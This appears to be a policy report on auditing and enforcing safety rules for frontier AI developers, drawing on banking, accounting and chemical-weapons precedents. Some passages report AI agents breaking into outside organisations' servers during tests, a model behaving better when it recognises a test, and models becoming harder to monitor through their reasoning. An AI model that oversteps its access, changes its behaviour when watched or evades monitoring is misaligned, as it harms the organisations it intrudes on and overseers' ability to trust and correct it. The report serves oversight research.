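Some developers have promised outsiders more access than any American law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a team that would work inside the company, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. The team would also help to assess the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

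An embedded team could have found Northmere's untested model in the first week, when someone could still have withdrawn it, whereas an annual auditor might have found it ten months later.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, because they have a legal right to be there, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there because the company had agreed to it. Even a legal right of access doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

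Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, the four organisations will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, depending on the assessment. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can choose what to look for, within the access OpenAI has agreed to.

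OpenAI also negotiated limits. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

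An earlier investigation shows why these terms matter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in using information from OpenAI. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had requested and had pointed to these assessments, among other documents. In a separate letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit. If it did, the company referred Congress to an audit that it had restricted.

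The Illinois auditor will probably see less than Apollo, but Northmere can't avoid the annual audit by withdrawing its consent. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, because its evaluations can include a model's source code and it can appoint independent experts to carry them out. But officials who visit for one investigation will know the company less well than a team that works there every day.

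A law that required embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, could combine the two kinds of access. It would also have to specify who chooses the evaluators and who decides on redactions. Otherwise the company could keep much of the control it has under a voluntary agreement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

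OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct that violated its policies and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also denied the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI has not published the specific reasons.

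Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that talking to METR was his job. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while it was going on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

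Even in the researchers' own letter, communication with METR is a stated reason for only one of the three dismissals. The letter explains the other two differently. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

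The two sides do not necessarily contradict each other about Korbak, since a company can object to how an employee shared information with an auditor without objecting to the audit. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy in force at the time to judge whether he broke a rule. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow auditors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

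Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

The law in Illinois would not fully solve this problem. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside auditors. An engineer who told Northmere's auditor about the untested model couldn't rely on that protection, although other employment laws might help.

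### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor may be reluctant to criticise a developer it depends on for income. The Transparency Coalition, which supports AI audits, replies that auditors have a reputation to protect, which a single fraud can destroy. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. But fear for its reputation did not make Andersen careful enough. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, and Andersen could have lost both by objecting.

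After Enron, the United States made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for choosing the auditor, restricted the consulting work auditors can sell to the same client, and created a public board to inspect audits. Illinois has adopted none of these measures for AI. California forbids auditors to assess their own work and lets people report misconduct, but its new laws don't provide for routine inspections of audits.

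Experimental evidence suggests that such rules matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

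Illinois could try something similar without finding new money. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment would be difficult while only a few firms can do the work, but officials could at least choose from a list.

Nonprofit evaluators face a similar problem. METR's Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also used a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

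METR's best defence is its published report, which OpenAI's credits evidently did not make flattering. Amodei links to METR's investigation when describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and gives the incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. An evaluator with less money or a weaker reputation might be tempted to be less frank, and a public fund for computing costs would remove that temptation.

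### Too few qualified people

Security and governance audits can draw on an existing profession, but model audits need people who understand how frontier systems work, and AI companies compete to hire them. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows for this by letting a developer go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it has searched for one and can't find one.

Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The field is closely connected, including their own team. One of them works at Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI, and an adviser to the team has since joined OpenAI. Of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic.

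The total number of people needed is small, however. Apollo's six people will spend four months on OpenAI, which is two person-years of work. If ten developers each needed one assessment of that size every year, 20 full-time evaluators could do it. Even 100 evaluators would be a small profession compared with accounting.

Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. California's 12-month rule would keep some of the best-informed people from auditing a company they had recently left. It applies only to those who had material responsibility for what is being audited, which seems a reasonable compromise. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. This may make recruitment easier, but auditors could still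 hope for a job offer from the client soon afterwards.

### Weak standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but very few exist for AI safety. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023.

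The auditor will therefore rely heavily on the developer's own framework. Northmere's conduct counted as a violation of its rule about biological tests because the rule was precise. A competitor that promised only to test "where appropriate" could do the same thing and pass the audit. Illinois has also given companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework.

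Under an earlier version of California's SB 813, according to an Assembly committee analysis, a state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and another for companies that substantially exceeded them. The final law sets out how an agency should recognise auditors but does not require the agency to set standards for the models they assess.

The best argument for starting with developers' own frameworks is that nobody yet knows enough to write good general rules. Illinois requires each framework to be public and to cover ten subjects, including security, incidents and internal use. Customers and legislators can therefore compare a company that names a test and a date with one that only promises to take care. Auditors who read several frameworks a year will also learn which promises they can check. Accounting standards developed similarly over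 decades, and many of the rules followed scandals.

Good standards don't guarantee good audits either. In 2023, inspectors from the US audit oversight board created after Enron reviewed a sample of audits, including some chosen because they were riskier, and found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of them. Without inspections, most of those failures would have gone unnoticed.

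An audit can also check the paperwork and miss the danger. In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate for good working conditions from an international auditing scheme. Less than a month later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Cooley sees the Illinois law as an attempt to avoid such a paper exercise, because it requires developers to demonstrate that their safety processes work as intended. Auditors can verify this only if they watch the processes in use or examine detailed records of them, which is another reason to give them access to staff and systems.

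### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it. In 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. A model can therefore pass a test because it is safe or because the test was too obvious.

Regulators have faced this problem before. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. An AI model, unlike Volkswagen's software, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

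Auditors of AI models can do something similar to the road measurements by studying records of real use. Apollo can use such records to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, and METR will examine records from a training run as well as from tests. Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside the models, which might reveal that a model has recognised a test even if its answers don't show it. All three methods need access that developers have so far given only voluntarily. An auditor with a right to "materials" in Illinois could probably demand the records, but might have to argue for the chance to run experiments on the model.

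Records of real use help less if auditors can't follow a model's reasoning. Many monitoring systems rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor this way, and quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as agreeing that the trend is negative. They want developers to avoid changes that worsen the trend while safety depends on monitoring. An auditor who can no longer follow a model's reasoning can still find out whether the company knew about the problem and used the model anyway.

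## Voluntary promises, penalties and refusal to comply

Evaluators can work inside OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies promised to let them in. Developers have made many similar promises since 2023, and researchers have scored how well companies kept some of them.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model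 Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores.

The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their models, and some build few models of their own. But the White House created no way to check on progress, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that scored zero has bad security or good security that it doesn't disclose.

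At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published by then against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure how much a company promises in writing, so the 18% is not comparable with the 53% from the White House scores, which measure published evidence of action.

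Many of the frameworks leave the company free to decide later whether to take a step such as pausing development, which it "may consider", and don't make clear who would decide. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow. Some companies weakened their promises in later versions without giving a clear reason.

The benchmark is demanding and follows an earlier proposal by one of the paper's authors. Even so, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Developers could therefore promise far more without having to devise new practices.

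### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, and by 9 September the company had disclosed four incidents in all. According to Anthropic's assessment, its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins in August and September.

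An outsider can't judge a disclosure without knowing when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the company told anyone. Press accounts of the EU's inquiry place the break-ins in the summer but give no exact dates for them or for their discovery. Readers can't tell whether a company kept quiet for a day or a month, or how long a model was inside someone else's systems before anybody noticed.

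Reporting deadlines do little about slow discovery. New York's 72-hour limit runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets a later deadline. A legislature could address this by requiring reports to give the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

In November, about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. The companies deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing facts at all, but each decided how much to publish and when.

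### The Paris Call

The newest set of promises is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting that President Macron hosted. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups as the first signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

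Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which a law that applies only once a model is on the market would not cover. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

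CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with what they already do. A company that wants no evaluators could therefore argue that it is keeping its promise. The signatories will only explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

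Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company making them, and be publicly verifiable. The Paris Call does somewhat better than the White House commitments on the second point because it has separate duties for governments and developers, but it does little better on verification. The Canadian text calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text adds "verification" to that list, but neither text sets a deadline or names a verifying body.

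### Why a company might break its promise

Suppose Northmere and an invented competitor, Calder, are about to release similar models. Each can spend two months on safety tests or skip them. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with Northmere's first.

| | Calder tests | Calder skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Northmere tests** | 500, 500 | 200, 700 |
| **Northmere skips** | 700, 200 | 300, 300 |

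A company that launches two months early by skipping the tests takes customers from its competitor. If both skip them, neither gets ahead, and both lose business when their models cause accidents.

If Calder tests, Northmere earns $700 million by skipping and $500 million by testing. If Calder skips, Northmere earns $300 million by skipping and $200 million by testing. Northmere does better by skipping in both cases, and so does Calder. Both therefore skip and earn $300 million each, although they would have earned $500 million each if both had tested. A promise to test changes none of these figures unless the company would lose customers, staff or investors by breaking it.

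A fine changes the companies' incentives if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is large enough. If the expected penalty is above $200 million, testing is Northmere's best choice whatever Calder does. With a one in four chance of paying, that requires a fine of more than $800 million. If the expected penalty is between $100 million and $200 million, each company would test only if it thought the other would skip testing, so one of them would probably still skip it.

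The result is different if the law cannot reach Calder. Facing an expected penalty of $375 million, Northmere tests and earns $200 million, while Calder skips testing and earns $700 million. Companies therefore have a reasonable point when they ask for the same rules to apply to their foreign competitors.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and some of their leaders care about safety for its own sake. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model even though no regulator could have forced it to. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* considers that choice reasonable but warns that the next company may choose differently.

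### What different sanctions cost

New York's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, or about ten and a half minutes' worth. California's maximum under SB 53 is also $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for the same developer, or about eleven days' revenue.

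Even if Northmere were certain to pay New York's first fine, it would gain $199 million by skipping the tests. The state would have to prove 68 separate violations before the fines exceeded $200 million. The EU's maximum fine would change Northmere's choice if the chance of paying it were above about 13%, but the Commission can set a lower fine.

| Sanction | Cost to a developer with $50 billion in revenue | Main weakness |
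|---|---|---|
| New York fine | $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Much cheaper than delaying a launch |
| EU fine | Up to $1.5 billion | May take years, and the company can appeal |
| Daily fine | New York, for failing to register: $365,000 a year. A platform under the EU's Digital Services Act: up to $6.8 million a day | Has little effect if the daily rate is low |
| Court order | Depends on the order; defying it is contempt of court | The court needs power over the company or its managers |
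| Removal from the market | If the EU provides a fifth of revenue, about $27 million a day | Customers lose the service too |
| Loss of access to chips | No new hardware for the next model | Very few governments can do it, and existing chips keep working |

On these figures, eight weeks without EU customers would cost as much as the maximum fine. Removal from the market also takes effect immediately, and the company can end it by complying. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

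A fine's effect depends largely on whether the authority can collect it. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, had no office in the EU and argued that European data protection law did not apply to it. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands nevertheless fined it a total of more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024. France added a further penalty because Clearview had not shown that it was complying, and the Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable. A developer that only released open models from abroad could resist in the same way, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily do so because they have European offices, staff and customers.

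### From information request to fine in the EU

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. The table gives the position of OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December 2026.

| Step | What the Commission can do | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | The Commission was assessing their replies |
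| Evaluation | Examine a model, including its source code, or appoint experts to do so | Not started |
| Order | Require compliance or safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company solely for giving false or incomplete answers or for refusing access for an evaluation. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could simply stay silent.

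The Commission first used these powers a few weeks after the summer's incidents, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

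The Commission asked more questions in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

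Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have argued that both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

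The provider of a model already on the market must assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission's argument seems easier to make for that model, or a close relative of it, than for one that a company never intends to sell. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a company for answering its questions poorly but not for the break-in that prompted them.

Even if the Act applies, it doesn't specify how much a developer must reduce a risk. Just Security calls this the Act's most important limitation, since the company largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. In an open letter that Uuk describes, CeSIA and other groups urge EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also ask the EU to develop its own ability to verify what companies report about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies'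 own statements.

### Who can compel a developer in the United States

State attorneys general have the clearest powers over frontier developers in the US, because California and New York have made disclosure compulsory. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required report, or that makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or whether it follows its own safety framework. But neither state's frontier AI law lets a regulator stop a release or require particular safeguards, according to Just Security.

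The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a single national standard.

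The June 2026 order on testing frontier models before release is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without paying a fine. Koonin writes in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that the order replaced a more ambitious draft, which the president withdrew because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

Federal agencies have some older powers. The Commerce Department controls exports of chips. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promises to test its models and then doesn't. Neither agency has a general power to make a developer explain how it manages catastrophic risks.

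*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes H.R. 9925, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and have an under secretary of commerce oversee them. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive those reports. The very largest would also have to hire federally licensed auditors.

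The bill went to two House committees: Energy and Commerce, where four of its sponsors sit, and Science, Space, and Technology. A bill lapses when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass this one before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers of that Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The two parties would still have to agree on whether a federal law should replace the state laws, a question that Restrepo says has held up federal AI policy for years.

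### The case for light regulation

Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts rules on how people use AI but doubts that governments can control its development, for three reasons. Inspectors have little to look for, as critics of the nuclear comparison also argue. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines, for example, looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. Governments also have strong reasons to evade an agreement that would weaken them against their rivals. And the benefits of AI, such as better cancer diagnosis, reach so many people that voters wouldn't support restraint for long.

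Koonin's argument about inspection is much stronger for small models than for frontier ones. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixteenth of New York's threshold. A training run large enough to reach New York's threshold is much harder to hide.

The second argument is harder to answer. If American companies delay their models to comply and companies elsewhere do not, the most careful developers are at a disadvantage, as Northmere would be if the law covered it but not Calder. But the size of the disadvantage depends on the rule. A two-month delay could cost Northmere hundreds of millions of dollars, while reporting a break-in to the government within 72 hours would cost it very little.

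Koonin supports some transparency and accountability for whoever leads the field, and disagrees with the Just Security article mainly about the power to stop a model. The article proposes licences for training runs above a compute threshold, and a power to pause a release if officials' own tests find an unacceptable risk. Koonin thinks mandatory tests before release would probably fail because the risks are too varied and the technology changes too quickly.

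Neither position deals fully with the summer's break-ins. They happened during tests, but the article's proposed pause would begin only when a developer wanted to release a model widely. With transparency, officials would have learned about the break-ins sooner, but the models would still have been in other people's systems. To prevent break-ins, a government would need rules on how developers isolate models during tests, and someone to check that developers follow them.

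### The free-speech objection

American companies can also challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since the *Zauderer* case of 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed some laws that require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, as long as the burden is reasonable. Courts are more sceptical of laws that make a company give an opinion.

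A federal appeals court applied this distinction to two California laws in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harm. Companies had to give those reports only to the state, on request, so keeping a filing confidential does not necessarily protect a law from this objection.

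A law that requires AI developers to disclose their safety frameworks is more open to a First Amendment challenge than one that requires them to disclose facts, such as the amount of compute in a training run, the owners of a company or the date of a break-in. A safety framework contains the company's judgement of which risks are catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable. The December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might compel disclosure in breach of the First Amendment, which suggests that the administration thought such challenges were promising.

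States can reasonably reply that a framework describes how a company will handle its own product, and that the company chooses most of what goes into it. They can add that the risk of a model helping someone make a virus is less politically disputed than the definition of hate speech. If the courts rejected this reply, a state could still require developers to report compute, test results and incidents, but it would probably have to drop questions about how much risk the company considers acceptable.

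## How an international treaty can reach private companies

In the example of Northmere and Calder, a large enough fine makes Northmere test its models, but Calder keeps skipping the tests if the law can't reach it. Governments usually deal with this problem through a treaty that commits each state to the same rules. The best working precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which covers thousands of privately owned plants and lets international inspectors into them.

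### From the convention to a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also have peaceful uses. Manufacturers of ballpoint pen ink, for example, use thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas. Member states therefore have to supervise companies that have no interest in weapons.

The convention binds only states, so it first requires them to pass laws. Each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and must enforce the ban with criminal penalties. It must also apply those penalties to its own citizens abroad. The convention does not require the same for companies abroad, so a foreign subsidiary is mainly subject to the law of the country where it operates.

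National laws to implement a treaty can take years. The US Congress passed its law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty, and American companies did not start filing declarations until 2000. They file them with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also controls exports of AI chips.

A company declares to its government which chemicals it makes or uses above set amounts. The government passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international inspectorate in The Hague. The rules are strictest for the few sites that make nerve agents and similar substances, for instance to test protective equipment. The rules for ordinary industry depend on the chemical.

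| What the plant handles | Declaration required above | Minimum notice of inspection | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ingredients of weapons with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year for most | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

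The OPCW has about 100 inspectors (Uppsala University, 2026). In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, they carried out 241 industry inspections, out of roughly 5,000 sites liable to inspection. At that rate, an average site would be inspected about once every twenty years, although the OPCW visits the more dangerous plants more often. Inspectors compare a plant's declaration with its records and equipment, and may take samples to check that it isn't making anything undeclared.

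The convention protects trade secrets in several ways. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the OPCW. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance, and its own officials accompany the team. In the most intrusive inspections, the state may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns some other way. The United States added its own protections. American officials need a warrant if a company refuses entry, no sample may leave the country for analysis, and the president can refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

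If inspectors find a violation, the OPCW raises it with the government, because it cannot fine or prosecute a company. International law does not automatically hold a state responsible for what a private company does, but the state breaks the convention if it has no law against the conduct or doesn't enforce its law. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the OPCW's members elect a 41-member Executive Council. The council can press the government to correct the violation. The full membership can suspend a state's rights, as it did with Syria's vote in 2021 after investigators found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons. It can also refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto.

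Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the council can stop it. Yet no state had requested one by 2025. A government that demands one publicly accuses another of cheating, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

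### What carries over to AI developers

The legal steps would work for AI with few changes. If the United States and Canada both joined an AI treaty modelled on the convention, Northmere would declare its models and training runs to the US government, and the owner of the data centre would declare its chips to the Canadian government. Both governments would pass the figures to an inspectorate, which could compare them. If only Canada joined, inspectors could still visit the data centre in Quebec, but Northmere could train its next model in a country outside the treaty.

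AI inspectors would have far fewer companies to cover. Belfield estimates five to ten frontier companies, so an inspectorate with a staff the size of the OPCW's could assign at least ten people to each, more than Apollo has at OpenAI.

The convention also gives states a commercial reason to join, because members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with non-members. An AI treaty could create the same incentive by restricting trade in advanced chips with non-members.

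Inspections would have to change. A developer can delete a model in minutes, whereas a chemical plant can't easily remove every trace of a banned substance in five days. Inspectors who arrived after five days' notice would therefore depend on bills, electricity meters and logs, and a 24-hour inspection would be too short to go through the records of a five-month training run. Logging off the computers protects a chemical company's recipes, but at a data centre it would hide the material inspectors need to examine.

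The lists would need faster updates too. The convention's members first changed its list of chemicals in 2019, a year after attackers used Novichok, an unlisted nerve agent, in Salisbury, England. Novichok was already illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The list only determines what companies must declare. An AI treaty could similarly ban dangerous conduct in general terms and use compute thresholds only to decide whom to inspect.

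Parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention already apply to AI developers. It forbids anyone to help make a chemical weapon "in any way", so member states must make it a crime for a developer to do so knowingly. But its rules on declarations and routine inspections don't cover data centres. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that AI companies do not answer to arms control regimes and are building their own system instead. Sofi's example is Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager for "Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives", whose main job would be to stop a model from helping someone make such weapons.

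### Checking regulators instead of companies

Aviation offers a model that needs far less access to companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, has audited national regulators since 1999. It does not inspect airlines or aircraft factories itself. The audits check whether each country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for granting licences and correcting faults.

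ICAO can't close an airline, but other governments can act on what it finds. After an audit in 2015 exposed serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new routes to the US. Thailand had to re-examine its airlines before ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, and the US didn't restore the rating until 2025.

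An AI treaty modelled on aviation regulation would have to leave each country free to refuse a model that the developer's home regulator had approved, because even a competent regulator can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration, one of the most respected regulators in the world, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China was able to ground the 737 MAX two days before the US did because each country controls its own airspace.

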